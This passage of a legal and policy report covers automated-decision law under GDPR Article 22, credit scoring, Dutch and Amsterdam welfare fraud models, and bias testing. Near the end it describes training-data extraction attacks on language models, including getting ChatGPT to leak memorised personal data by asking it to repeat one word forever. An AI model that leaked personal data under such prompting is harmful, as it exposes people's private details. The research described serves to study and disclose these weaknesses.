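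If that argument had succeeded, nobody would have owed OQ an explanation, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision and the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call *SCHUFA*, the CJEU closed this gap by holding that a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

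Under this reasoning, a court looks for human involvement in the scoring rather than in the bank's decision. SCHUFA's software calculated the score by itself, so the score was solely automated regardless of what the bank's clerk did. The clerk's role matters only as evidence of how much the bank's decision depended on the score. The ruling thus applies a rule about actions to the inference that precedes the action, as long as the action nearly always follows.

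SCHUFA's legal position also depends on how its customers use its scores. The same score is a decision if it goes to a bank that always follows it, but only information if it goes to a bank that weighs it against other evidence. As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about how lenders used it. A credit agency can't easily know how each customer uses its scores, and a regulator investigating the agency needs evidence from the banks.

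If the score is a decision, the agency needs an exception. The German court considered section 31 of Germany's data protection act, which lets businesses use a score if the data behind it is demonstrably relevant under a recognized statistical method and does not consist only of addresses. The court doubted that section 31 provided the exception, because it regulates the use of scores and not their calculation. The CJEU left that question to the German court. It ruled that a national law authorizing automated decisions must protect people against errors and discrimination, and may not settle in advance how a company's interests weigh against a person's rights.

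Other courts soon used the test outside banking. Later in December 2023, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied it to software that estimated job seekers' chances of finding work. It told the lower court to find out how heavily the employment service's counselors relied on the estimates.

### One refusal, three ways of deciding

The woman in Lyon had an 11 percent predicted chance of default, and the bank refuses applicants above 8 percent. Whether Article 22 covers the bank's refusal depends on what happened between the calculation of her score and the refusal letter.

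| How the bank decided | Does Article 22 apply? | What would prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Software refused her automatically | Yes | The software's settings and time stamps |
| A clerk saw the score and followed it, as he always does | Yes, on the reasoning in SCHUFA | How often clerks depart from the score, how long they spend on a file, whether they may overrule it |
| A clerk weighed the score against her payslips and a phone call, and sometimes lends to people above 8 percent | No | Notes in the file, and loans that went against the score |

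The second row requires a small legal step beyond OQ's case. In that case, one company calculated the score and another refused the loan, whereas the bank in Lyon runs the model itself, so the Court's worry about two companies that each owe the borrower nothing does not arise. The Court's main point still applies, because a score can largely determine the outcome whoever calculates it. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the judgment covers banks whose employees take part but follow the score for almost all decisions.

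The Court gave no percentage for "almost all". If 1,000 applicants a year score above the limit and the clerks lend to three of them, the score is clearly determining the result, but if they lend to 150, it is uncertain whether it is. A low number of loans isn't conclusive either, since a careful clerk who reads every file will usually agree with a good model.

A better test would be to show clerks some false scores. A regulator could have the bank take 100 old files of applicants with a 3 percent risk, display the risk as 11 percent, and count how many the clerks refuse. Clerks who read the payslips should question many of those scores, while clerks who only look at the number will refuse all 100. The test would take the bank a few days and give the regulator much better evidence than a written policy requiring "human review".

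Under the 2018 guidelines, the reviewer should also have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered similar factors in April 2023, in a case brought by Uber drivers whose accounts the company had closed for alleged fraud. Uber said employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found their involvement was little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what qualifications the reviewers had. A company must be able to demonstrate that it complies with the GDPR, and a bank without records of what its clerks did would struggle to do so.

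If the clerk really weighed other evidence, the woman loses the protection of Article 22, including its right to contest the decision. Until recently, this gave lenders a reason to put a person somewhere in the process. The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026, mostly removes that reason. It lets a borrower ask for an explanation and a human review whenever the credit check involves automated processing, even if a person made the final decision. It also forbids lenders from using special-category data to judge creditworthiness, so the bank has to ignore the church and the pharmacy. From December 2027, the AI Act should add a right to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision.

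None of these rules entitles the woman to a loan. If the bank broke Article 22, a regulator can fine it and order it to change its process, and she can claim damages for any harm she can prove. A clerk then reviews her application and may refuse it again.

### What a company has to explain

A person can't effectively contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, but for years it was unclear how much information that required.

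The case that settled the question began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, CK, a phone contract costing €10 a month. An automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her creditworthiness insufficient. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". This information appeared to be wrong, because it suggested that her credit was good. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had not explained enough, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had already met its obligation.

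CK went back to court, and the judges appointed an expert to determine what information she needed. The expert said the agency should give CK the data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data got the same value. So that CK could check its answer, the agency would also have to list the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

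In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step does not satisfy this right, because most people could not understand it. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell a person how far different data about them would have changed the result.

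A simple credit model shows how that could work. Suppose the bank in Lyon uses logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about the applicant into a total *z* and converts the total into a probability of default:

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^−*z*)

The woman's total is −2.09, which gives 11 percent. The bank's limit of 8 percent is a total of −2.44, so hers is 0.35 too high. Suppose each extra €100 of monthly income lowers the total by 0.09, and each overdraft in the past year raises it by 0.2.

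| Change in her data | New risk | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | Refused |
| One overdraft fewer | 9.2% | Refused |
| Two overdrafts fewer | 7.7% | Accepted |
| €400 more income a month | 7.9% | Accepted |

The bank could tell her in one sentence that she would have got the loan with two fewer overdrafts or €400 more in monthly income. She could then dispute the overdrafts if, for example, one was the bank's mistake and another belonged to someone with a similar name. Otherwise, she would know what to change before applying again.

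She cannot tell from the table whether an overdraft deserves that much weight, or whether the model underestimates people from her part of the city. Somebody would have to compare many applicants to find that out, which is roughly what the Vienna expert's list of other scores would have allowed. Also, when a model has thousands of inputs, many different changes would reverse the refusal, and the bank can choose which ones to mention, probably income before postcode.

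The Court also held that a company may not withhold information just because it considers it a trade secret. The company must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law generally denied access when it would reveal a business secret, and the Court held that EU law does not allow such a blanket rule. The regulator can therefore examine the model even if the borrower never can. How much that helps depends on whether the regulator employs people who can understand it.

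German authorities have begun to enforce the right. In 2025, Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company about €492,000 for failing to explain properly why its software had rejected credit card applications from people with good credit. OQ had complained to the regulator about SCHUFA in October 2018, and in November 2025 the court in Wiesbaden ruled that SCHUFA owed her a fuller explanation of her score. SCHUFA has since introduced a simpler score based on 12 criteria, which consumers can look up.

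### Whether reviewers notice wrong recommendations

Article 22 is based on the assumption that a person who takes part in a decision can improve it. Researchers have tested that assumption, with mostly discouraging results.

The European Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, ran one of the largest experiments. Gaudeul and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,400 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany and asked them to choose among job or loan applicants with the help of AI recommendations. Some participants got a system designed to be fair and others got one that discriminated, and the two groups were about equally likely to follow the recommendations. Participants' own prejudices also affected their choices, and in later interviews some said they would put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The applicants were fictional and nobody's career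 depended on the answers, so participants may have taken less care than they would at work.

Reviewers would miss discrimination because they see files one at a time, and the pattern is visible only across hundreds of them. A clerk who sees one woman with a risk of 11 percent can't tell that the model would have given a man with the same finances 7 percent.

People can also adopt an AI system's bias. Wilson and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to pick candidates for 16 occupations, some of them with advice from a simulated AI system that favored one race. Without advice, or with neutral advice, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the system strongly favored one group, they chose that group up to 90 percent of the time.

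Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), by contrast, ran three experiments in the Netherlands and found no sign that people trusted an algorithm more than a human expert who gave the same advice. In the second experiment, with 904 participants, people were more likely to follow advice that matched ethnic stereotypes, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The 1,345 civil servants in the third experiment did not show this tendency. They took part shortly after a national scandal over a discriminatory government algorithm, which had probably made them more careful.

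The best evidence for human review comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who answer calls about possible child neglect see a risk score before deciding whether to investigate. A technical fault once caused the system to show some wrong scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. Cheng and colleagues (2022) compared four years of staff decisions with what the algorithm would have decided alone. The algorithm alone would have produced a 20 percent gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated, and the staff reduced it to 9 percent.

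The call screeners had heard the caller and could look up records that the algorithm did not use. The participants in the Joint Research Centre's laboratory experiment had little information beyond what the software used, and the same is true of a loan clerk with a score and an application form on the screen. This supports the distinction in SCHUFA between following a score and weighing it, because a reviewer needs other evidence to weigh the score against.

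However, more discretion does not always produce better decisions. Angelova and colleagues (2023) studied American judges who could overrule an algorithm's advice on bail. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm in the cases where they overruled it, and most of that group did no better than chance. The other 10 percent were more accurate and fairer than the algorithm. A bank that requires all its clerks to use their own judgment may therefore turn down more people who would have repaid.

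### The plan to relax Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the GDPR and other data laws. It is separate from the law that postponed parts of the AI Act. The package included a new version of Article 22 and a clause that would make it easier to train AI on personal data.

The Commission's new text kept the three exceptions but said when companies may make automated decisions, rather than giving people a right not to be subject to them. It also changed the exception for contracts, so that automation could count as necessary even if a human could have made the same decision. The bank in Lyon could then refuse loans automatically without showing that its loan officers were unable to make those decisions. It would still have to offer a human review to anyone who asked.

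AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), from the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes this as a move away from the general ban. That overstates the formal change a little, because companies would still need one of three grounds. In practice, the contract exception could cover most of the decisions people worry about, since loans, insurance policies and jobs all start with a contract. An employer could argue that it receives so many applications that it needs software to reject applicants. EU law goes in the opposite direction for people who work through apps. Under the Platform Work Directive, only a human may decide to suspend or close a worker's account.

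Businesses wanted simpler rules. According to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026), the Commission estimated that the changes as a whole would save companies up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. Data protection authorities' best-known criticism was of another part of the package, a narrower definition of personal data. But the new Article 22 would also have overridden the authorities' narrow reading of "necessary".

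The experiments on human review support both sides of this dispute. If clerks mostly approve what the software recommends, the present rule makes banks pay for reviews that protect hardly anyone, which favors the Commission's text. But that text also relies on human review, after the refusal. The later review is probably more useful, because an applicant who complains brings facts the model didn't have, such as a new job or a mistaken overdraft. The reviewer is then more like the call screeners in Allegheny County. But most refused applicants never complain, and a bias that affects all of them equally will not show up in the few files that are reviewed.

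The EU's governments, which negotiate in the Council, showed little support for the change. Their first draft appears to have dropped it, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups that welcomed the decision. Agence Europe's *Cyprus presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reports that a later draft went further, restating in a recital that people have the right, with exceptions, not to be subject to automated processing. In June the Council's presidency listed the ways its text still simplified the GDPR, but did not include automated decisions. The presidency's note, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), argues that simplification should not alter the GDPR's core principles. It adds that many governments were unhappy that the Commission had not assessed the effects of its proposal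 beforehand.

The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) does not list a change to Article 22 among the main points, so the Council seems to have kept to its earlier course. Svenskt Näringsliv, the Swedish business confederation, complained in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the package as a whole had taken a step in entirely the wrong direction.

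The European Parliament has not yet agreed its own position. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that members of the Parliament have proposed more than 1,000 amendments to the package. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects a position in February 2027. The two sides can start to negotiate only then, and the Commission's version could return as part of a bargain. Until they agree on a new law, Article 22 applies as the Court of Justice has interpreted it.

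### Britain, California and Colorado

Britain has already made a change like the one the Commission wanted, and has gone further. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in UK law with four new articles, which took effect on 5 February 2026. Companies may now generally use software alone to make significant decisions, on most of the GDPR's legal grounds, including legitimate interest. They must tell people about such decisions and let them comment, get a human to intervene, and contest the outcome.

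The old restrictions still apply when a decision relies even partly on special-category data. The company then needs explicit consent, or it must show a substantial public interest and also show that the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorized by law. British law also defines a solely automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement, and anyone assessing that involvement must consider how far the decision depended on profiling. This is close to the test in SCHUFA.

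The British reform therefore makes a rule about actions depend on the data used. If the woman lived in Leeds, a bank could refuse her automatically based on her income and debts. If its model also used her payments to a pharmacy, the stricter rule might apply. This gives the bank a good reason to remove such payments from the data. But if proxies such as her shopping remain, it is hard to say which rule covers her.

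California's privacy agency completed its rules on automated decisions in September 2025, and businesses must comply from 1 January 2027. The rules cover significant decisions about lending, housing, education, jobs and health care, but only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. For a decision to fall outside the rules, a human reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyze it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A clerk who always follows the score doesn't meet that standard. When the rules apply, people get a notice beforehand, can ask how the technology reached its result, and can often opt out, although a business may offer an appeal to a human instead.

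These rules may do little for a bank's customers, because California's privacy law exempts much of the personal data that federal financial law covers. But an older federal law, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant its specific main reasons, or tell them how to get those reasons, whether a person or a program made the decision.

Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024. It would have required companies to assess their systems' effects and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. After businesses objected, legislators delayed it to June 2026 and then, in May 2026, replaced it with a narrower law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new law applies when a system materially influences an important decision, so it can still apply when a human is involved. A company must tell people that it uses such a system. After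 an unfavorable result, it has 30 days to explain the system's role, and people can correct wrong data and ask for a human review.

| | When the rule applies | May software decide alone? | After a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 22 | Software alone decides, or others draw strongly on its score | Only under three exceptions | Explanation, human review, right to contest |
| UK | No meaningful human involvement | Generally yes, with strict limits for special-category data | Information, human review, right to contest |
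| California, from 2027 | Technology replaces or substantially replaces a human decision | Yes, but people can often opt out | Explanation on request, sometimes an appeal |
| Colorado, from 2027 | A system materially influences the decision | Yes | Explanation within 30 days, correction, human review |

Under Colorado's test, a regulator would only have to show that the score made a real difference to the decision, whereas a regulator applying the GDPR may need months of records to show that the clerk always followed the score. But Colorado does not ban automated refusals, so a lender there can refuse every applicant by software as long as it sends the explanations and reviews the cases of those who ask.

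## Welfare fraud scoring and the removal of sensitive data

Governments score people who claim benefits, usually to choose which claims staff should check for errors or fraud. When a scoring system treats some groups worse than others, an input rule that removes nationality, ethnicity and similar data may not be enough to fix it. The Dutch tax authority removed nationality from its childcare benefits model in 2018, but the parents in the childcare scandal had suffered mostly from what officials did after the scoring. The city of Amsterdam later built a welfare model that never used nationality, and it was still biased.

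### Nationality in the childcare benefits model

The benefits office of the Dutch tax authority helps about 583,000 households pay for childcare. It pays in advance and checks most claims afterwards, which leaves room for fraud. In one notorious case, a gang brought people over from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names. The office then focused even more on catching fraudsters.

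*De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 investigation report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), explains how the office chose whom to check. From 2013, the office used a model trained on examples of correct and incorrect claims. The model compared new claims with those examples on several dozen indicators, such as the number of children and the distance between home and childcare, and gave each claim a risk score between 0 and 1. Every month, staff checked the 100 highest-scoring claims by hand.

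One indicator was whether the applicant was Dutch. The office's director told investigators that not being Dutch raised the score, but could not produce a high score by itself. Nationality had some connection with entitlement, because a foreigner's right to the benefit depends on living in the country lawfully. But the model had no indicator for lawful residence, so the nationality indicator gave a German engineer in Eindhoven the same mark as a person with no right to stay in the country.

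The official who received a flagged claim could not see which indicators had raised its score, but could hold back the payment and ask the parent for documents.

The tax authority's model counted a Dutch citizen with a second passport simply as Dutch, which some news reports got slightly wrong. NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020) reported that the system still listed over 1.4 million people as dual nationals in May 2018, and that this affected their chances of getting the benefit. The office had no good reason to keep those records, but the model didn't use them. Outside the model, staff looked up second nationalities when they investigated organized fraud, because they thought a large group of applicants with the same nationality could be a sign of it. One employee emailed to ask for a list of the year's claims by "ethnicity", to see if anything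 looked strange. The tax authority later explained that the employee had meant nationality.

The office dropped the nationality indicator in October 2018 because the indicator no longer improved the model's predictions.

### From a flag to a debt

A high score sent the claim to an official, who asked for proof. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how parents who tried to find out what was wrong or missing often got no answer. The score did not itself create a debt, but if the office found the proof inadequate, it could stop the benefit and reclaim what it had already paid.

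The amounts were large because, until October 2019, the authority and the country's highest administrative court read the law to mean that a parent who could not prove she had paid her full share of the costs lost the entire benefit. Suppose childcare cost €12,000 a year, of which the state paid €10,000 and a parent was supposed to pay €2,000. If she could prove only €1,500 of her own payments, she owed the state the full €10,000, rather than the roughly €417 she would have owed under a proportional rule. Parents whom the authority accused of intent or gross negligence also could not get a normal payment plan.

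Nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, faced false accusations of fraud over six years, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The scandal brought down the Dutch government in January 2021. The official count of victims is higher and includes more kinds of mistreatment. According to the Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), 69,577 parents had applied for redress by the end of 2025, and the state had recognized 43,753 of them as victims. Each recognized victim receives at least €30,000, and the average award is about €40,400 before claims for additional damage. These figures do not include the victims' partners and children.

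The newspaper NRC reported in June 2026 that at least 20,000 parents had wrongly received compensation. State secretary Sandra Palmen rejected this claim in the Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026). She argued that the mailing records behind it show only that the office sent a standard letter, not how the parent responded. She also refused to reassess the cases, so a more exact number may never exist.

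Palmen's letter lists five signs that officials had treated a parent with prejudice: stopping her benefit without looking at her case individually, demanding too many documents, running a "zero tolerance" investigation, not asking again when information was missing, and cutting the benefit over the slightest irregularity. All five concern how officials treated the parent after she was selected, and they apply whether or not a model selected her.

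### Which rule could have prevented the harm

Using nationality in the model harmed foreigners by making them more likely to be checked. The minister of finance admitted this before the regulator fined him €2.75 million, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021). The fine covered keeping unneeded records of second nationalities, using nationality as an indicator in the model, and using it in fraud investigations. A second fine, of €3.7 million, followed in April 2022 for a blacklist of suspected fraudsters that broke privacy law in six ways, according to DutchNews.nl's *Tax office fined €3.7m for breaking privacy law with fraud suspect blacklist* (2022).

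An input rule was the right kind of rule for this harm, and the Netherlands already had one, which allowed public bodies to process only the personal data they needed for their task. The regulator decided that nationality was not special-category data here, because a passport does not directly reveal ethnic origin, but using it was still unlawful because it failed the ordinary test of necessity. This is a reason to prefer broad input rules to lists of sensitive traits.

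The rule failed because the regulator learned the facts too late. After receiving a tip in April 2017, it questioned the tax authority, which answered in July that it held no data on second nationalities and did not use nationality to select these parents for extra checks. In April 2019 the director of the benefits office conceded that this answer was wrong or incomplete. The model's scorecards, which listed every indicator and its points, settled the matter, but the oldest documentation dated from March 2016, so the regulator could not confirm earlier use. It also could not find out how often staff had searched by nationality, because an employee had deleted the searches, citing the GDPR. The regulator issued the first fine three years after the indicator was removed.

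Removing nationality from the model in 2013 would have done little to reduce the debts. The office would still have checked 100 claims a month, and the parents checked would have faced the same silence and all-or-nothing repayment, though fewer of them would have been foreigners. Many migrants' children are Dutch citizens, and the model already counted them as Dutch. Other parents came under suspicion because the office was investigating their childcare agency.

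An action rule could have prevented most of this by requiring the office to tell parents what was missing, examine each case before stopping a payment, and reclaim only the unproven part. A parent who received a repayment demand could have enforced such a rule without knowing that a model existed. The court established a rule of this kind when it changed its position in October 2019, but that was too late for most of the victims. Article 22 of the GDPR would have been a weaker tool, because an official looked at each flagged claim and the office could have argued that no decision was solely automated. Fair recovery rules alone, however, would still have left foreign parents waiting longer for their money and sending in more paperwork than Dutch parents.

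The tax authority's other models are still in question. Bits of Freedom's *How the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens became a consultant to the Internal Revenue Service* (2025) cites a report that more than 50 of its algorithms, many of them used to check tax returns, are illegal. The tax authority considers this exaggerated because the regulator wrote only that it "questions" whether they comply.

### How a postcode replaces a deleted label

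Even a complete ban on using group membership can fail if the model uses a proxy for it. Suppose 2,000 people apply for welfare, half from group A and half from group B. Mistakes are equally common in both groups, but caseworkers have long been suspicious of group B. In every postcode, they have investigated 30 percent of group B and 10 percent of group A. The city trains a model on these decisions, deleting the group label but keeping the postcode.

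| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Live in the north | 200 | 800 |
| Live in the south | 800 | 200 |
| Investigated by caseworkers | 100 (10%) | 300 (30%) |
| Investigated with the model | 80 (8%) | 320 (32%) |

In the old records, caseworkers investigated 260 of the 1,000 people in the north and 140 of the 1,000 in the south. The model therefore gives everyone in the north the same score, which is higher than the score for people in the south. The city still has enough staff for 400 investigations, so it picks 400 people at random from the north. Four in five of them belong to group B. The gap between the two groups' investigation rates has grown from 20 percentage points to 24, although the model was given no data on group membership.

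Deleting the postcode would solve the problem here because the example has no other data. In a real file, a person's housing, savings and past addresses may each reveal some of the same information, and an official needs at least some of these details to judge a claim. The city has to count how many people from each group the model selects to find out how much of the gap remains, and it needs the label it deleted to do that.

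### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam started designing Smart Check in 2019, as the childcare scandal was becoming public. The city intended the model to replace the caseworkers who decide which welfare applications need investigation. It hoped to investigate fewer people, find more of the applications with errors and avoid €2.4 million a year in wrongly paid benefits. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of investigations find nothing wrong.

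The model used 15 features, including an applicant's total assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided postcodes because they could be proxies. It chose a type of model that adds up each feature's contribution, so that staff could see what had raised a score, which officials in the childcare case could not. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, one employee would check whether a flagged application needed investigation, another would investigate it and a third would make the final decision.

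The city dropped some variables, including age, at the request of a council of welfare recipients and their advocates. The council still wanted the city to abandon the algorithm, which it called "disproportionate", pointing out that only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent.

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analyzes the results. The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, and anyone above a score of 0.56 was flagged. The first version did this to Dutch and non-Dutch applicants:

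| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Applicants with nothing to investigate who were flagged anyway | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated foreigners worse on the first three measures but Dutch applicants worse on the last, because flags against Dutch applicants were more often mistaken. The measures can disagree because investigators had judged different shares of the two groups worth investigating. The figures imply that these shares were about 47 percent of the Dutch applicants in this data and 60 percent of the others. When the shares differ, reducing the gap on one measure generally widens it on another. The data also can't show whether foreigners really made more mistakes or investigators were quicker to suspect them, because the investigators supplied the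 labels.

The city decided to equalize the second measure, the share of each group that the model wrongly flags, so that no group would face a disproportionate number of needless investigations. Although the model did not use nationality, it was about 30 percent more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one.

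### What happened after reweighting

To correct this, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among non-Western applicants, cases that had deserved investigation counted for less, and cases that had not deserved it counted for more. For Western applicants, the city did the reverse. This weakened the link between suspicion and the features non-Western applicants tended to share. Staff needed to know applicants' nationality to make this change, even though the finished model did not use nationality to score anyone.

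In tests, the difference between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, but the gap between parents and people without children grew. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that a model could be fair to migrants on average and still unfair to migrant women.

In 2023 the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications.

| Method of selection | Nationality more often wrongly flagged | Gender more often wrongly flagged |
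|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, live | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The bias had reversed. The model also flagged more people than the city wanted and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. According to Lighthouse Reports, it flagged too many people because the cutoff of 0.56 was too low for ordinary applicants. Over half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7 percent of people. A higher cutoff would have fixed the excess flags. Nobody has explained why the bias reversed. The correction may have gone too far for the people who applied that summer, and with so few applications, some of the change could be chance.

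The project team asked for about another year. Its manager admitted that the city could not "definitely" say that "this is not discriminating". In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot. Smart Check had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. The public register marks Smart Check as out of use but still lists fairer treatment and better accuracy among the system's advantages.

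Amsterdam went back to relying on its caseworkers, whose choices its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objected that this was also a decision with consequences. He has a point, although a biased caseworker affects only the cases she handles, and the city could at least try to retrain her. Amsterdam knows about this bias only because it measured it for comparison with the model.

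### Permission to test for bias

These comparisons required data on nationality and gender. Amsterdam had that data, and neither is a special category under the GDPR. Testing for bias by ethnicity, religion or disability would have been much harder. The breakdowns that Lighthouse Reports received were by citizenship, so a Dutch citizen whose parents came from Morocco counted as Dutch. In June 2020, the tax authority finished erasing Dutch citizens' second nationalities from its benefits system, as the law required. As a result, it can no longer use those records to check whether its models select dual nationals more often.

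The AI Act's permission to use special-category data for bias testing is meant to solve this problem. It began as Article 10(5), alongside the duty of providers of high-risk systems to look for harmful bias in their data and correct it. High-risk systems include many that decide on welfare benefits. EU legislators justified the wider permission in Article 4a by declaring bias detection a substantial public interest, which is one of the GDPR's grounds for using such data. They gave the example of tools that score applications for public permits.

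Article 4a of the EU AI Act permits this processing only where it is "strictly necessary". The organization must follow limits on sharing and keeping the data, pseudonymize it, restrict its reuse by technical means and document who has access. It must also record why it needed the data and why no alternative would have worked.

Amsterdam could probably justify using real data to check whether a model wrongly flags citizens of Moroccan origin, because made-up applicants would not show how the model treats real ones. Deleting that data after the first correction would be more of a problem. Smart Check looked fair after the reweighting but biased again a few months later, so the city would have to collect the data again to notice the change.

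The ban on sharing stops others from obtaining sensitive data through a bias test, but it also keeps that data from independent auditors. Lighthouse Reports never saw individual records from Smart Check, even though Article 4a did not apply. It designed tests, and the city ran them and returned totals. The city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results. If the bank in Lyon collected applicants' ethnicity, it could not send the data to the software company that built the credit model, even though only that company can retrain the model.

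Article 4a also does not supply data. The bank would have to ask applicants for their ethnicity or guess it from their names. Many applicants would refuse to answer, and guessing would introduce new errors. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that extending the article to deployers and other systems creates no duty to test. An organization that would rather not know can therefore choose not to test, unless another law requires it. For providers of high-risk systems, the duty to examine their data starts in December 2027 at the earliest, but Article 4a's permission already applies.

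### The privacy objection

Europe's data protection authorities accepted the aim but were wary of the wider permission. In January 2026 they recommended allowing such processing only where strictly necessary, with a clearly limited scope and robust safeguards, according to the National Law Review. The final text keeps the strict necessity test. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) nevertheless counts the rules on special-category data among the safeguards that the amendments weaken or complicate.

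The objection is strongest when people have reason to fear the organization doing the test. Before the Second World War, Dutch population registers recorded religion, and the German occupiers later used them to find Jews. In a less extreme case, the tax authority kept second nationalities for years without needing them and ran an unlawful blacklist. Under Article 4a, an agency like this could justify holding data on its citizens' ethnicity with its own written explanation. An inspector can check whether the agency deleted the data, but only after it has had the chance to misuse it.

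Refusing all such data also makes bias harder to detect. A parent whose benefit is stopped cannot tell whether the office stops the benefits of people like her twice as often as those of others. A national statistics office can sometimes make the comparison instead. In 2024 Statistics Netherlands supplied grouped figures on the origins of students whom the Dutch student finance agency had selected for fraud checks. The agency's selection rules used no data on origin, yet it had picked students with a non-European migration background more often than others. The agency did not have to receive any individual student's origin. Grouped figures can reveal a bias, but reweighting individual training cases, as Amsterdam did, requires more detailed data.

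## Generative models: what they may learn from and what they may produce

Amsterdam's welfare model learned from 3,400 past investigations. Generative models, which produce text, pictures, sound or video, learn from billions of web pages and images, many of them about people who have never dealt with the developer. European regulators have argued since 2023 about what data developers may take for training and on what legal ground. In 2026 EU legislators banned certain systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, regardless of what data those systems learned from.

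### How personal data enters a model

To train a language model, software breaks text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and has the model predict each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, the software slightly changes the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the correct tokens become more likely. The finished model can reproduce facts about a person, especially facts that appeared on many pages, even though it contains no list of people.

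Suppose a plumber in Lyon has put her mobile number on several websites. The number starts with 06, which leaves eight digits to guess. A model trained on no data about her would give each correct digit a 10 percent chance, so it would produce her number about once in 100 million attempts. If training has raised the chance of each correct digit to 50 percent, the model would produce it about once in 256 attempts. Someone who asked 1,000 times would see it about four times on average. Any particular wrong number would usually turn up less often, so the right one would stand out. At 90 percent per digit, the model would give her number in about 43 percent of its answers.

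Researchers have extracted such data from real models. Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, generated a large amount of text with OpenAI's GPT-2 and picked out 1,800 passages that looked memorized. Of these, 604 were copies of training text, and some contained names, phone numbers and email addresses. Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, asked ChatGPT to repeat the word "poem" forever. It eventually began to print other text, and for about $200 the researchers collected more than 10,000 passages from its training data. OpenAI blocked the trick, but few people would have thought to test for it, so it is hard for any developer to prove that no other trick exists.

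In other cases, an attacker may learn only that a person's record was in the training set. If the model was trained on patients of an addiction clinic, that would be enough to harm the person, because it would reveal that they had been a patient there.

### Why one person is hard to delete

The GDPR lets people demand the erasure of their data in some circumstances, for example when a company processed it unlawfully. If a plumber's web page was used to train a model, the developer can search the training set for her name and delete what it finds. It can't do the same with the model, because every training step starts from the parameters that earlier steps produced. The effect of her page is spread across the parameters and mixed with the effects of everything that came later.

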